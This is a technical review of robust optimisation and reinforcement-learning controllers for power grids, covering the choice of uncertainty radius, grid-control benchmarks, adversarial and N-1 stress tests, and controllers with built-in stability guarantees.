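A virtual power plant is a group of buildings, batteries and small generators that one controller runs as a unit. Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants*, simulated one in Oslo that trades with the grid at uncertain prices. Their controller uses optimisation, not RL. Each hour it plans the next 24 hours and carries out only the first step.

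The worst-case expected cost of an hour has a simple form here:

expected cost + ε|a|,

where a is roughly the energy bought from the grid minus the energy sold to it. The radius ε works like a fee on every unit traded. The table gives the change in revenue compared with the same controller at radius zero.

| Radius | Spring, 30 days | Autumn, 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.82% | +0.69% |
| 0.5 | +0.68% | +0.76% |
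| 1 | −1.21% | −0.88% |
| 2 | −3.02% | −7.77% |

A small fee probably blocks trades whose expected profit is smaller than the error in the price forecast. A large fee also blocks good trades. The best result in spring was a gain of €9 on revenue of €1,046. Perfect forecasts would have brought in €1,502, so better forecasting could raise revenue far more than a better radius could. The study records revenue but not failures, so it measures only one side of the trade-off.

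*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Electricity Imbalance* (2024) found a similar curve for a system with renewable generation and storage. It used data from 2019 for planning and tested the plans on samples from 2020 and 2021. Average cost fell from 72.01 at a radius of 0.2 to 60.31 at 0.01, then rose to 65.24 at 0.001. The final rise is more likely due to overfitting the 2019 data than to over-conservatism, the paper's explanation, because the smallest radius is the least cautious setting. Large radii kept constraint violations below 1 percent, and small ones made violations more likely.

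Protection against errors in estimated probabilities can cost very little. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (2025) compares a robust optimiser with one that treats its estimated probabilities as exact, on a small local network that supplies electricity and heat. The robust optimiser lowered profit by $1.68, from about $593, and reduced the probability of cutting off some electricity demand from 8.7 to 0.3 percent.

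The shape of these curves differs between systems, however, so an operator can't assume that a curve measured on one will apply to another. In the virtual power plant, raising the radius from 1 to 2 made the autumn loss almost nine times larger. In *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), an optimisation study of local bodies that buy electricity for residents, cost rises with the amount of price uncertainty allowed and then levels off.

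### Planning for rare extreme events

A Wasserstein set can make a rare event look much more likely than it is in the data. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this for optimisers used to decide how much wind, solar and storage to build.

In their small example, demand is usually between 1 and 2 but has a 1 percent chance of reaching 4. With a radius of 0.15, the adversary can move 7.5 percentage points of probability from 2 to 4, since 0.075 × 2 = 0.15. This raises the chance of the extreme event to 8.5 percent, and the planner builds three times as much extra capacity. The Wasserstein distance does not reflect that the event has become 8.5 times as likely.

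Shen and colleagues add relative entropy, which does respond to such ratios:

(1 − β) × Wasserstein distance + β × relative entropy ≤ radius.

They then varied β on a five-bus test grid, recalculating the radius each time. The extreme event was a day with very little wind and sun, which made up 2.2 percent of the historical record. Its worst-case probability was 15.0 percent with the ordinary Wasserstein set (β = 0), fell to 7.5 percent at β = 0.97, and approached 3.6 percent as β neared 1.

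At β = 0.97, the planner bought 28 megawatt-hours of storage instead of 55. On later data, the cost on normal days fell by 8.5 percent. On extreme days, the average unserved demand was 165 megawatt-hours with the new plan and 166 with the old one. The extra storage evidently did little for reliability, so the cheaper plan was the better choice in this test no matter how often extreme days occur. But neither plan came close to meeting all demand on those days.

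The method achieves this by giving up the main advantage of Wasserstein sets, which is that they can include events absent from the data. Shen and colleagues prove that their combined set, like one based on relative entropy alone, excludes all such events. The method can moderate the response to a wind drought that has happened before, but it assigns zero probability to a drought longer than any on record, however large the set's radius.

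### How designers choose a radius

Recke and Hudoba de Badyn name backtesting, cross-validation and finite-sample bounds as ways to choose a radius. Shen and colleagues use a fourth method, the bootstrap. All four methods rely on recorded data, and each has trouble with events missing from that data.

In backtesting, the designer runs the controller on past data with several radii and picks the one that would have done best. If the data contain no ice storm, preparing for one only adds cost, so the test favours a radius too small to include one. The virtual power plant's best radius was 0.25 in spring and 0.5 in autumn, so even for ordinary prices the best radius depends on which month's data the designer uses.

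Cross-validation divides the record into parts, fits the controller on some and tests it on the others, then repeats this with different parts held out. This guards against choosing a radius that happens to suit one period. It can't test the controller on an event that isn't in the record.

The bootstrap estimates how much the data might have differed by chance. It draws many new samples from the record, measures how far each is from the original, and sets the radius to include, for example, 95 percent of them. Because the samples are drawn only from the record, none can include an event that never happened, and about 37 percent omit an event that happened on one day of a 1,000-day record.

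Finite-sample bounds make uncertainty more explicit by giving a radius or a failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. They usually require independent samples from one unchanging distribution. If ten years of daily records contain no instance of a particular failure, its rate is below about 0.08 percent a day at 95 percent confidence, which still allows one roughly every three years. The bound doesn't show what the failure would look like or how much damage it would do.

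Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, try to cover change as well. Their optimiser uses cars in a parking lot as a shared battery, and its certified failure rate is

rate calculated from the samples + μ/R.

μ is how far future conditions may drift from the data, and R is how much error the planner allows for in each recorded sample. With μ at 0.001, an R of 0.01 adds 10 percentage points to the certified rate, while an R of 0.1 adds only one. But a larger R also tends to raise the first term, because more samples constrain the plan. Pantazis and colleagues try 30 values of R and keep the one with the lowest total, after adjusting the confidence level for the repeated attempts. In tests on synthetic data, the robust plan stayed within its certified rate under 40 shifted distributions,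 but the researchers had scaled those shifts to fit within μ. On a real system, someone has to choose μ, and the size of a future change can't be determined from data recorded before it.

More data doesn't always make the uncertainty set smaller. *Two-Stage Robust Optimal Operation of Distribution Networks* (2024) built sets of possible solar output from increasing amounts of data and found that some parts of the set grew, because the early samples had missed conditions that appeared later.

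Another approach adjusts the radius during operation. *Learning with Adaptive Conservativeness for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a network operator that pays owners of small generators and batteries to help with voltage control. The operator uses optimisation and doesn't know in advance how the owners will respond. After each round, the method compares the planned worst-case costs and voltage violations with the actual ones, and reduces the radius if the plan was too pessimistic.

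In a small simulation with one operator and one group of devices, the radius fell from 0.01 to zero. This is reasonable when conditions are stable, because the operator's estimates improve as data accumulate. Liang and colleagues expected the best radius to settle slightly above zero if conditions kept changing. But when they widened the range of possible responses every round, the radius still fell to zero. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it is also a warning, because the method removed all caution from the controller while uncertainty was growing. Ten years without a major storm would tend to lower the radius for a power grid in the same way.

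Testing against artificial disturbances fills some of the gaps in the record, but the best degree of caution then depends on the disturbances chosen. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried radii from 1 to 50 on a simulated hopping robot, with a larger radius meaning more caution. A small radius was enough under weak noise, but strong noise called for 20 or 50. For a grid, engineers would first have to decide how severe a storm to simulate, and that decision would determine the radius.

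### Whether robustness always costs performance

Robust training cannot improve on a policy that already earns the highest possible return under the expected, or nominal, conditions when both are judged under those conditions. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses the term "price of robustness" for the performance that a robust solution gives up in the nominal case. This loss is zero or positive when measured against a true optimum.

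Robust control may sacrifice little performance under nominal conditions. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares the best robust policy with the best nominal one on small control problems where both can be computed. It varies the radius, which limits how far the noise distribution can depart from the nominal one, from 0 to 10. The robust policies had much lower worst-case costs, and their nominal costs were not much higher. These systems are linear with smooth costs, so they differ greatly from a power grid, where one switching action can redirect hundreds of megawatts.

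When a robust controller outperforms an ordinary one under normal conditions, the ordinary one must have fallen short of the optimum. This was probably true of the controller that Pan and colleagues retrained against a learned adversary. Such an adversary forces an undertrained policy into heavily loaded states that it would seldom reach in ordinary training. If some of those states also occur on normal days and require the same response, what the policy learns from the adversary helps on those days too.

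Training for one situation doesn't carry over to another when the two call for different actions. In the earlier dispatch example, training against the higher trip rate teaches the controller to pay for security it doesn't need at the lower rate, and more training won't remove that expense.

A controller can also perform poorly because it is optimal for training data that are slightly wrong. A modest radius then corrects for estimation error, which probably explains the gains in the virtual power plant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect for controllers learned from recorded data, whose average cost fell as the radius rose to a tuned value. The 3 percent gain in taxi profits could have either cause, since Nguyen and colleagues trained on 24 days of data and tested on the following seven.

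To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train the ordinary policy on varied but non-adversarial conditions until it stops improving, then test it and the robust policy on both the training distribution and new data. On a small grid, they could also compare both policies with a directly computed optimum. If the robust policy's advantage disappears with longer ordinary training, it came from undertraining of the ordinary policy. If the advantage appears only on new data, it came from errors in the model.

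## Benchmarks and stress tests of finished policies

Controllers are hard to compare when their designers choose their own tests, so a benchmark gives every controller the same tasks. A stress test is a search for conditions in which a finished policy fails.

### A month on RL2Grid

Marchesini and colleagues built the RL2Grid benchmark with engineers from the grid operators RTE (France), 50Hertz (Germany) and National Grid ESO (Britain). It has 39 basic tasks on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 of them the controller switches lines and busbars, and in the other seven it changes generator output.

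The main score is the survival rate, the share of a simulated month that passes before some demand goes unmet or part of the grid loses its connection. It doesn't measure how safely the grid ran. The simulator disconnects a line only after it has been overloaded for more than two five-minute steps, so a controller that keeps causing shorter overloads can still score 1.

The table shows switching results for three standard algorithms: PPO, DQN (which estimates the value of each action and takes the best) and SAC (which also earns reward for varying its actions). The first number in each cell is the algorithm's score on its own, and the second is its score with the better of two simple operator rules.

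| Grid | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, no random outages | 0.07 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.56 |
| 36 substations, random outages | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.06 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.13 |
| 118 substations, no random outages | 0.06 → 0.18 | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 118 substations, random outages | 0.07 → 0.27 | 0.04 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.19 |

PPO with a rule kept the smallest grid running for almost the whole month, but it kept the largest grid with outages running for only 28% of the month, or about eight days. Outages can't explain the drop, because the best score on the 118-substation grid without outages was even lower.

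These scores also come from the easiest level, where the controller chooses among 50 actions instead of about 73,000. Marchesini and colleagues simulated actions and kept the 50 after which the grid survived longest. On the other hand, they stopped each training run after 48 hours and used standard algorithms, so the scores are a baseline for other researchers rather than the best RL can do.

### Why two operator rules helped so much

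Under the idle rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its limit. The recovery rule also waits for a line to reach 95 percent before using the policy, but meanwhile it returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time. On the larger grids, adding a rule usually raised the score more than changing the algorithm did. The algorithm mattered more on the 14-substation grid, where PPO did well without a rule.

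A month has 8,064 steps, and most of them require no action. Suppose a half-trained policy makes a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 actions. If it acts at every step, its chance of finishing the month is 0.03 percent. A rule that lets it act on only 2 percent of the steps raises that chance to 85 percent without improving the policy.

The rules also make learning easier. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) explain that in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a later benchmark with a similar idle rule, rewards keep accumulating while the policy waits. The rewards from a quiet afternoon then count toward the result of one decision, whereas a policy without the rules would have to make dozens of decisions and work out which mattered.

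The recovery rule outperformed the idle rule on all the larger grids, by the widest margin where random outages occurred. This fits the finding by Lautenbacher and colleagues that staying near the normal layout helps a grid survive failures. On the 14-substation grid, which had no random outages, the idle rule did better.

Both rules stop the policy from preparing for the loss of a line, a drawback that the survival rate doesn't show. A grid with every line at 90 percent may collapse when one line trips. The published tables also leave out a controller that never acts, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the policy and how much from leaving the grid alone.

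### Constraints that increased violations

Marchesini and colleagues also trained PPO with explicit constraints on the 14-substation grid. One version allowed no unmet demand or disconnected areas, and another capped the total number of line overloads and resulting disconnections in an episode. The training objective was

reward − λ × (violations − permitted violations),

where the weight λ grows for as long as the policy breaks the constraint. The constrained policies survived for less time than ordinary PPO and still often exceeded their limits. Their overloads were even worse than those of the unconstrained policies. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the problem too hard to optimise.

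For unmet demand, a likely reason is that a violation ends the episode, so ordinary PPO already loses all later reward when one occurs. The constraint adds a penalty but no information about how to avoid the violation. Because no violations are permitted, λ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs everything else the policy could learn from.

A different training method gave better results on a grid with six substations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini recorded the states in which a policy tended to act unsafely and restarted some training episodes from them. Across 50 runs per method, this raised the reward and reduced violations. It also improved algorithms with constraints like those in RL2Grid. Restarting from dangerous states trains the policy on much the same situations as an adversary would. Because the grid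 was small, it is unclear whether the method would help on one with 118 substations.

### Newer scores

Researchers have since reported higher scores, though mostly under different conditions. Zetto and colleagues' search-based controller did about as well on the 14-substation grid as PPO with the idle rule, which had far fewer actions to choose from. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) tests neural networks that process the grid as a set of connected points. The best one finished 96.7 percent of held-out episodes. Adding data on where the power from a lost line would flow raised a weaker design's completion rate from 86.7 to 92.4 percent.

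Test length can greatly affect survival scores. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a grid with 59 lines but ends each episode after 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, so a controller that always failed on the second day would still get a perfect survival score.

*MARL2GRID-TR* divides the 118-substation grid among 11 switching agents, much as real operators divide control between regions, and finds that current methods still struggle. The difficulty is unevenly split, with one agent choosing from 52 actions and another from 65,706, because a single large substation can account for most of the possible arrangements. The benchmark also uses week-long episodes for this grid. If the original RL2Grid scores came from episodes of that length, a score of 0.28 would mean two days of operation, not eight.

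### Testing a controller with false measurements

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, test a controller with false data instead of outages, partly because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to measure robustness. They use three "perturbation agents", programs that change the data the controller receives but not the simulated grid itself.

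The random agent imitates ordinary sensor faults. At each step it may pick one measurement and either set it to zero or multiply it by a random factor. A fault lasts six steps on average, so if a new one appears at every step, about six are active at any time.

The gradient agent changes measurements at every step to lower the controller's rating of the action it would otherwise choose. It has no access to the inside of the neural network, so it moves each measurement slightly up and down and estimates from the output which direction does more harm. Each measurement must stay within 10 percent of its true value. Tjhay and colleagues take this limit from earlier research, which found that control-room software that checks measurements against each other cannot detect errors up to that size.

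The learned agent uses RL to decide when and how to attack. It can push the controller towards a chosen action by changing measurements within the same 10 percent limit. It can also replace selected measurements with zero or a very large number, and the limit doesn't apply to those replacements.

To measure robustness, Tjhay and colleagues compare the controller's total reward and survival time with and without false data. They also count how many decisions change and score how similar each new action is to the original. Suppose the controller would have moved a line and a load to another busbar, but false data makes it move only the line. The actions score 1 for affecting the same substation. The change they share is half of the first action and all of the second, for an average of 0.75. The similarity score is the mean of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.875.

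Their resilience measures are how long the controller's performance falls, how long it takes to recover, and how much reward it loses in between. In one example under the gradient agent, the reward fell for about 190 steps, or 16 hours, and recovered over the next nine.

The tests ran an existing controller on the 14-substation grid for 35 episodes of up to four weeks each. The controller kept more than 90 percent of its normal reward and survival time under the gradient agent and all but the most frequent random faults, but less than 30 percent of each under the learned agent.

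| False data | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault per step | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random, new fault at every step | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The learned agent changed only about one decision in 19, so a controller can make the right choice almost all the time and still fail to keep the grid running. But this result doesn't show that timing caused the damage, because the learned agent could also make larger changes to measurements, such as setting them to zero or an enormous number, which a simple plausibility check might catch. Limiting the agent to 10 percent changes would separate the effect of timing from the effect of implausible data.

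A more serious problem with the recovery measures is that the controller scored best on two of them against the learned agent, whose attack caused the most blackouts. The controller's reward dropped less often per 1,000 steps than under any other attacker, and its worst drop was the smallest. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the worst failures contribute few steps to the averages. A recovery score needs to count a blackout as a failure to recover.

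### Two earlier tests

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, made a comparison that the voltage trials in the previous sections lacked. They gave false measurements both to learned controllers and to a conventional one that plans ahead with a simplified model of the grid. The errors were at most 5 percent, and the attacker could query each controller but not see inside it. These are the average rewards on a 39-bus grid:

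| Controller | True measurements | Random errors | Errors chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| A2C (learned) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| PPO (learned) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

With true measurements, A2C matched the conventional controller, so an ordinary simulator trial would have shown no difference between them. Random measurement errors would have revealed only part of the difference that appeared under attack. On a six-bus grid, PPO did best with true measurements and worst under attack. Rewards varied widely between tests, but the gap under attack was large on both grids.

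Chen and colleagues also attacked a topology controller and cut its average survival from 17.9 steps to 4.9. This result is weak evidence about good controllers, since this one lasted only about 90 minutes even with true measurements.

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) applied N-k screening, a standard engineering check, to a learned controller with one policy for normal conditions and another that takes over when a line nears its limit. They raised demand by 25 percent on the 14-substation grid and removed every combination of one to five of its 20 lines, nearly 21,700 cases. An opponent then kept cutting heavily loaded lines.

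The average survival scores, which appear to be out of 100, were 95.10 after the loss of one line and 99.11 after the loss of five. Without a controller, they were 70.20 and 0.93. Averages are the wrong summary for a security check because they can hide a failure. If the grid fully survived 19 of the 20 single-line losses but collapsed almost at once after the other, it would average about 95 and still fail the N-1 rule.

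It is also odd that the controller did better with more lines missing. It may have reconnected them early in each test, which wouldn't be possible if a storm had brought down the towers. Peter and Korkali could have checked this by comparing their controller with a simple one that only reconnects lines, but they compared it only with having no controller.

A controller trained to minimise cascading failures often let one catastrophic failure black out the grid quickly, which left no time for a cascade. A low cascade count can therefore be a misleading test score. Training the controller to maximise survival instead also made cascades rarer.

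### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a controller

The tests above fix a disturbance and measure the damage. Search-based testing instead fixes a requirement, such as "no line ever exceeds its limit", and looks for the smallest change to the system that makes the controller break it. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, build on their earlier measure of robustness, the range of changes under which a controller still meets its requirement. Nobody can compute the whole range for a neural network in a complex simulator, because it would mean checking every possible run of every changed system. They look for

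the smallest distance ‖δ − δ₀‖ for which the worst margin is below zero,

where δ₀ is the expected system and δ a changed one. The margin is the distance from breaking the requirement at the most dangerous moment of a run. If a line peaks at 92 percent of its limit, the margin is 8 points, and if it peaks at 103 percent, the margin is −3.

The method divides each change by its range to combine different kinds of change. If engineers consider breaker delays of up to 10 minutes and demand up to 10 percent above forecast, a failure with a 2-minute delay and 1.5 percent extra demand is at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25.

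The search has two layers. The upper layer selects changed systems, and the lower layer runs up to 100 simulations of each to find the run with the worst margin. The upper layer uses these margins to select the next systems, moving towards the boundary between safe and unsafe systems. It tries 100 systems in total, so one search takes up to 10,000 simulations.

Zhang and colleagues tested this two-layer search on six simulated systems, including cars, a lunar lander and a water tank, but no power grid. For the lander, an existing one-layer method found no failures, while the two-layer search found one at a distance of 0.026. For a cart balancing a pole, the nearest failure was at 0.300 with the one-layer method and 0.285 with the two-layer search. An extra search rule lowered this to 0.256. The smallest failure found is only an upper limit on what the controller can tolerate, so an engineer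 who had stopped after the first method might have assumed that changes up to 0.300 were safe when they were not.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared directed and random search for failures in a conventional cruise controller. Random search found one failure in 300 samples, while directed search found at least one in each of three runs of 100. Neither found a failure in a fuel controller within the range of sensor errors its manufacturer specified.

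The 2023 study also compared learned and conventional controllers. The learned ones usually failed more abruptly, going from a comfortable margin to a violation after a small further change. A policy that passes tests at normal demand and at 10 percent extra may therefore still fail in between. Conventional controllers often tolerated a wider range of changes, but for the water tank, the conventional controller's nearest failure was at 0.06, compared with 0.30 for the learned one.

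### Random, exhaustive and tailored tests

A single failure proves that a policy can fail in the simulator. Engineers can replay the failure, check whether the simulator is realistic at that point, and retrain the policy. They should also check whether any controller could have prevented the failure, because some combinations of lost lines make it impossible to supply all customers. A test with no failures proves much less, because it covers only the cases tried.

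Tests with random opponents can show roughly how often a policy fails if simulated outages are as frequent and varied as real ones, but they are poor at finding rare weaknesses. Suppose a policy on the 118-substation grid fails only if one particular line of the 186 trips between 6 and 7 p.m. An opponent that cuts one random line a day at a random hour has a 1 in 4,464 chance of triggering the failure each day. The test would have to simulate about 37 years of operation to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

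An exhaustive N-1 check tries the loss of each line at every step, so it would find the same weakness on the first simulated day. A month on this grid has about 1.5 million such cases. Simulating the hour after each loss, to see how the policy responds, takes 18 million steps. This is a lot of computing, but it is easy to divide among many machines. Testing pairs of lines would raise the number of cases to about 139 million, and false measurements can't all be listed because they vary continuously. The check also covers only the demand and weather in the simulated month.

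An adversary tailored to the policy can search those larger spaces, including sequences of failures and false data. Pan and colleagues and Tjhay and colleagues each trained an adversary that did more harm than random disturbances. If such an adversary finds no weakness, engineers can check that it is strong enough by running it on a policy with a known weakness.

Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks replace random opponents with exhaustive N-1 checks, tailored adversaries or both. For single line losses, the exhaustive check is better because it can't miss a listed case. Tailored adversaries are more useful for multiple failures and false measurements, where a complete check is impractical. Both kinds of test must be repeated after every retraining, because a new policy will put the grid in states the old one never reached.

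## Controllers with the guarantee built in

Retraining a policy makes its old test results obsolete. Some designs avoid this for one property, such as stability, by restricting the policy so that the property holds regardless of training. The restriction can be built into the structure of the neural network, or a separate calculation can correct the network's output before the equipment acts on it.

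### A quantity that can only fall

Most of these guarantees use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling whenever the system is away from the resting point, the system must end up there, so there is no need to simulate every path it might take. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction is such a function.

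Suppose a small grid behaves like one large spinning machine and has p megawatts more generation than demand. Its frequency rises until two effects absorb the surplus. Damping takes up D megawatts for each hertz of deviation ω, and batteries take up a further u(ω). With M for inertia,

M × (rate of change of ω) = p − Dω − u(ω).

The frequency rests at the deviation ω* where the right-hand side is zero. As a Lyapunov function, take V = ½M(ω − ω*)², whose rate of change is

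−D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

The first term is negative everywhere except at the resting point. The second term can't be positive if u increases with ω, because its two bracketed factors then have the same sign. Any increasing response therefore stabilises this grid, whatever the grid's inertia, damping or surplus.

Even if the batteries always push in the right direction, the frequency can settle at more than one value. Suppose D is 100 megawatts per hertz, and a learned response rises steadily to 30 megawatts at 0.1 hertz above normal, then falls to 10 megawatts at 0.2 hertz and beyond. With a surplus of 35 megawatts, the frequency can settle at about 0.09 hertz or at 0.25 hertz above normal, depending on where it starts. Training runs that always began near the normal frequency would reach only the better of the two.

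### Learned frequency control

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) extends this argument to a whole transmission grid. Primary control is the automatic response in the first seconds after a disturbance. The usual rule, droop, makes each device's response proportional to the frequency deviation. Inverters can follow almost any response curve, so a learned curve might do better.

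Each controller measures only the frequency at its own bus. The Lyapunov function combines the energy of the spinning machines with the energy stored in the angles between them. Power flows along a line when the machines at its ends differ in angle. Cui and colleagues prove that if every controller's response increases with its local frequency deviation, the grid returns to a single resting point.

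To ensure that the response never decreases, they build each network as a chain of straight segments. Training adjusts the slopes of the segments, and the design keeps those slopes from going below zero. They also prove that such a network can approximate any reasonably smooth increasing curve as closely as desired, so the design excludes very little beyond the curves that would break the guarantee.

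Real devices have a maximum output. Capping the curve at that maximum makes it flat but not decreasing, so the system remains stable. But once the batteries reach their limits, damping has to absorb the remaining imbalance, and the frequency may settle well away from 50 hertz. The theorem guarantees that the frequency settles, but not that it settles within the legal range. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses the same kind of increasing network but bases the response on an accumulated error, the standard way to remove a lasting offset.

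The proof assumes lines without energy losses, voltages fixed at their intended levels, a simple model of each generator and controllers that respond without delay. It doesn't depend on the grid's layout or on the values of the inertia or line strengths. A controller that is stable on the intact grid therefore stays stable after a line trips, provided that the damaged grid has an equilibrium and starts close enough to it. Few other methods for making a learned controller robust cover line outages that nobody listed in advance.

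As stated, the theorem guarantees recovery from any state in which connected machines are less than 90 degrees apart, which is too broad. Two generators can start at the same angle but at very different speeds, and swing more than 90 degrees apart before damping slows them. The Lyapunov function falls only while the angle differences stay under 90 degrees, and the proof doesn't show that they do. The guarantee is better read as applying to moderate disturbances, though it is unclear how large these can be.

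In simulations of a 39-bus grid, the learned controllers had an average loss about 11 percent lower than the best linear droop controller. The loss combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. After a sudden rise in demand, both kinds of controller let the frequency move about equally far, but the learned ones used less effort. The simulator included turbine governors and the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. The proof leaves both out, so the simulations are some evidence that stability doesn't depend on those simplifications.

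An unrestricted network's loss settled down normally in training, but in testing the network made the grid oscillate violently. Cui and colleagues explain that training can check only a finite number of cases. Each training run also simulated only two seconds, so an oscillation that grew slowly might hardly have affected the loss. The restricted network also reached a lower training loss, so the guarantee did not measurably worsen performance in this trial.

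### Voltage control and the limits of an inverter

An inverter that manages voltage can follow a similar rule. In Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, each inverter does nothing while its local voltage is within limits. Outside them, it changes its reactive power at a rate that increases with the size of the violation. The proof uses a simplified model,

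v = Xq + v₀,

where q lists the reactive power at each bus, v₀ is the voltage that demand and solar output would produce on their own, and X describes the wires. (The model works with squared voltages, which makes no difference to the argument.) In a network that branches like a tree, X has a property called positive definiteness: any pattern of reactive power changes moves the voltages in broadly the same direction. This holds for any wire sizes, so the controllers don't need to know X.

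The Lyapunov function here is zero only when every inverter has stopped adjusting, which happens only when every voltage is within the permitted band. The theorem therefore guarantees that all voltages return to that band, a stronger result than the one for frequency.

The guarantee cannot fully hold on a real network. The theorem requires a controller at every bus, unlimited reactive power and a response that grows without limit. If solar panels push the voltage to 1.08 and the inverters can lower it by only 0.02, no controller can bring it below 1.06.

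In simulations, the controller with the built-in guarantee brought voltage back within limits in a third less time than a linear rule, with a control cost more than 30 percent lower. A standard RL algorithm often failed to stabilise the voltage.

The proof also treats time as continuous, but an inverter acts in steps and can overshoot, as in the Oldenburg trials. If one step changes the voltage by more than twice the error, the error grows. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds an upper limit on the steepness of the response that tightens as the time between steps grows. Its controllers cut the cost by about 27 percent and the recovery time by about 24 percent compared with the linear rule. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) also finds that networks with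 a stability constraint outperform both linear controllers and unconstrained networks.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, include the limits on reactive power. At each step, an inverter moves a fraction ε of the way towards a target that never exceeds its capacity. The voltages settle if the targets fall as voltages rise and

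ε < min{ 1, 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²) },

where L is the steepness of the target rule and ‖X‖ the largest effect that reactive power has on voltage. If L‖X‖ is 3, an inverter may cover less than a fifth of the distance in one step.

The guarantee is weaker with realistic equipment. The voltages settle at a single resting point, but that point may be outside the limits. Yuan and colleagues train the target rule to imitate an optimiser's solutions, which should usually lead to a good resting point, but the proof does not guarantee this.

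Their condition applies to all the inverters together, so each inverter can use its neighbours' readings as well as its own. Earlier designs required each inverter to satisfy the condition separately, using only its own voltage. On the real, nonlinear grid, the proof guarantees stability only near the resting point, and the paper leaves the size of that region to future work.

These voltage proofs assume that demand and solar output stay constant while the inverters respond. The Oldenburg attacker violates that assumption because it kept shifting its reactive power back and forth. The proofs also don't cover false readings.

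### Correcting the network's output

A guarantee based on increasing responses works only where the physics is suitable. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general approach that starts from classical robust control.

An engineer first derives a simple linear controller together with a Lyapunov function that decreases despite any disturbance within a stated bound. At each moment, an action is considered safe if it would make this function decrease fast enough even under the worst disturbance within that bound. If the neural network outputs a safe action, the equipment carries it out. Otherwise, a projection replaces it with the closest safe action.

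Suppose a deviation x grows by itself and follows

rate of change of x = x + u + w,

where u is the control action and the disturbance w can be at most half the size of x. Take V = x² and require it to fall at a rate of at least V. When x is 1, the worst disturbance is 0.5, so the requirement is 2(1 + u + 0.5) ≤ −1, or u ≤ −2. A proposal of −3 goes through unchanged, and a proposal of −1 becomes −2. There is always at least one safe action, because the linear controller u = −2x meets the requirement in every state.

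The projection stays in place after training, whereas Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' battery controller mixed safe and unsafe actions during training and then removed the correction. Donti and colleagues also train the network through the projection, so the network learns which actions will actually be carried out.

The method was tested on several simulated systems, including a small drone and a microgrid with a storage device and a solar inverter. Each controller had its own search for the disturbance that would harm it most. The table gives the cost, so lower is better.

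| Controller | Microgrid, expected conditions | Microgrid, worst disturbance | Drone, expected conditions | Drone, worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PPO | 0.61 | Unstable | 7.7 | 137.6 |
| Robust linear controller | 0.73 | 0.99 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Adversarial training, no guarantee | 0.67 | 2.17 | 12.2 | 63.1 |
| PPO with projection | 0.61 | 8.91 | 8.3 | 26.5 |

On the microgrid, the projected network performed as well as the unrestricted one under expected conditions, with a cost 16 percent lower than the robust linear controller's. Under the worst disturbance it stayed stable, as guaranteed, but its cost was nine times the linear controller's. Adversarial training, which has no guarantee, had a much lower worst-case cost than the projected network. The projected network's worst-case cost was probably high because the guarantee covers stability but puts no useful limit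 on cost, and the training rewarded performance only under expected conditions.

On the drone, by contrast, the projected network performed far better than the other controllers under the worst disturbance. A microgrid operator concerned about the worst case might therefore reasonably keep the linear controller, but there is little reason to use it on the drone. The amount of performance lost to the guarantee under expected conditions also varies. On one artificial system, the projected network scored 33, where lower is better, compared with 21 for the unrestricted network and 253 for the robust linear controller.

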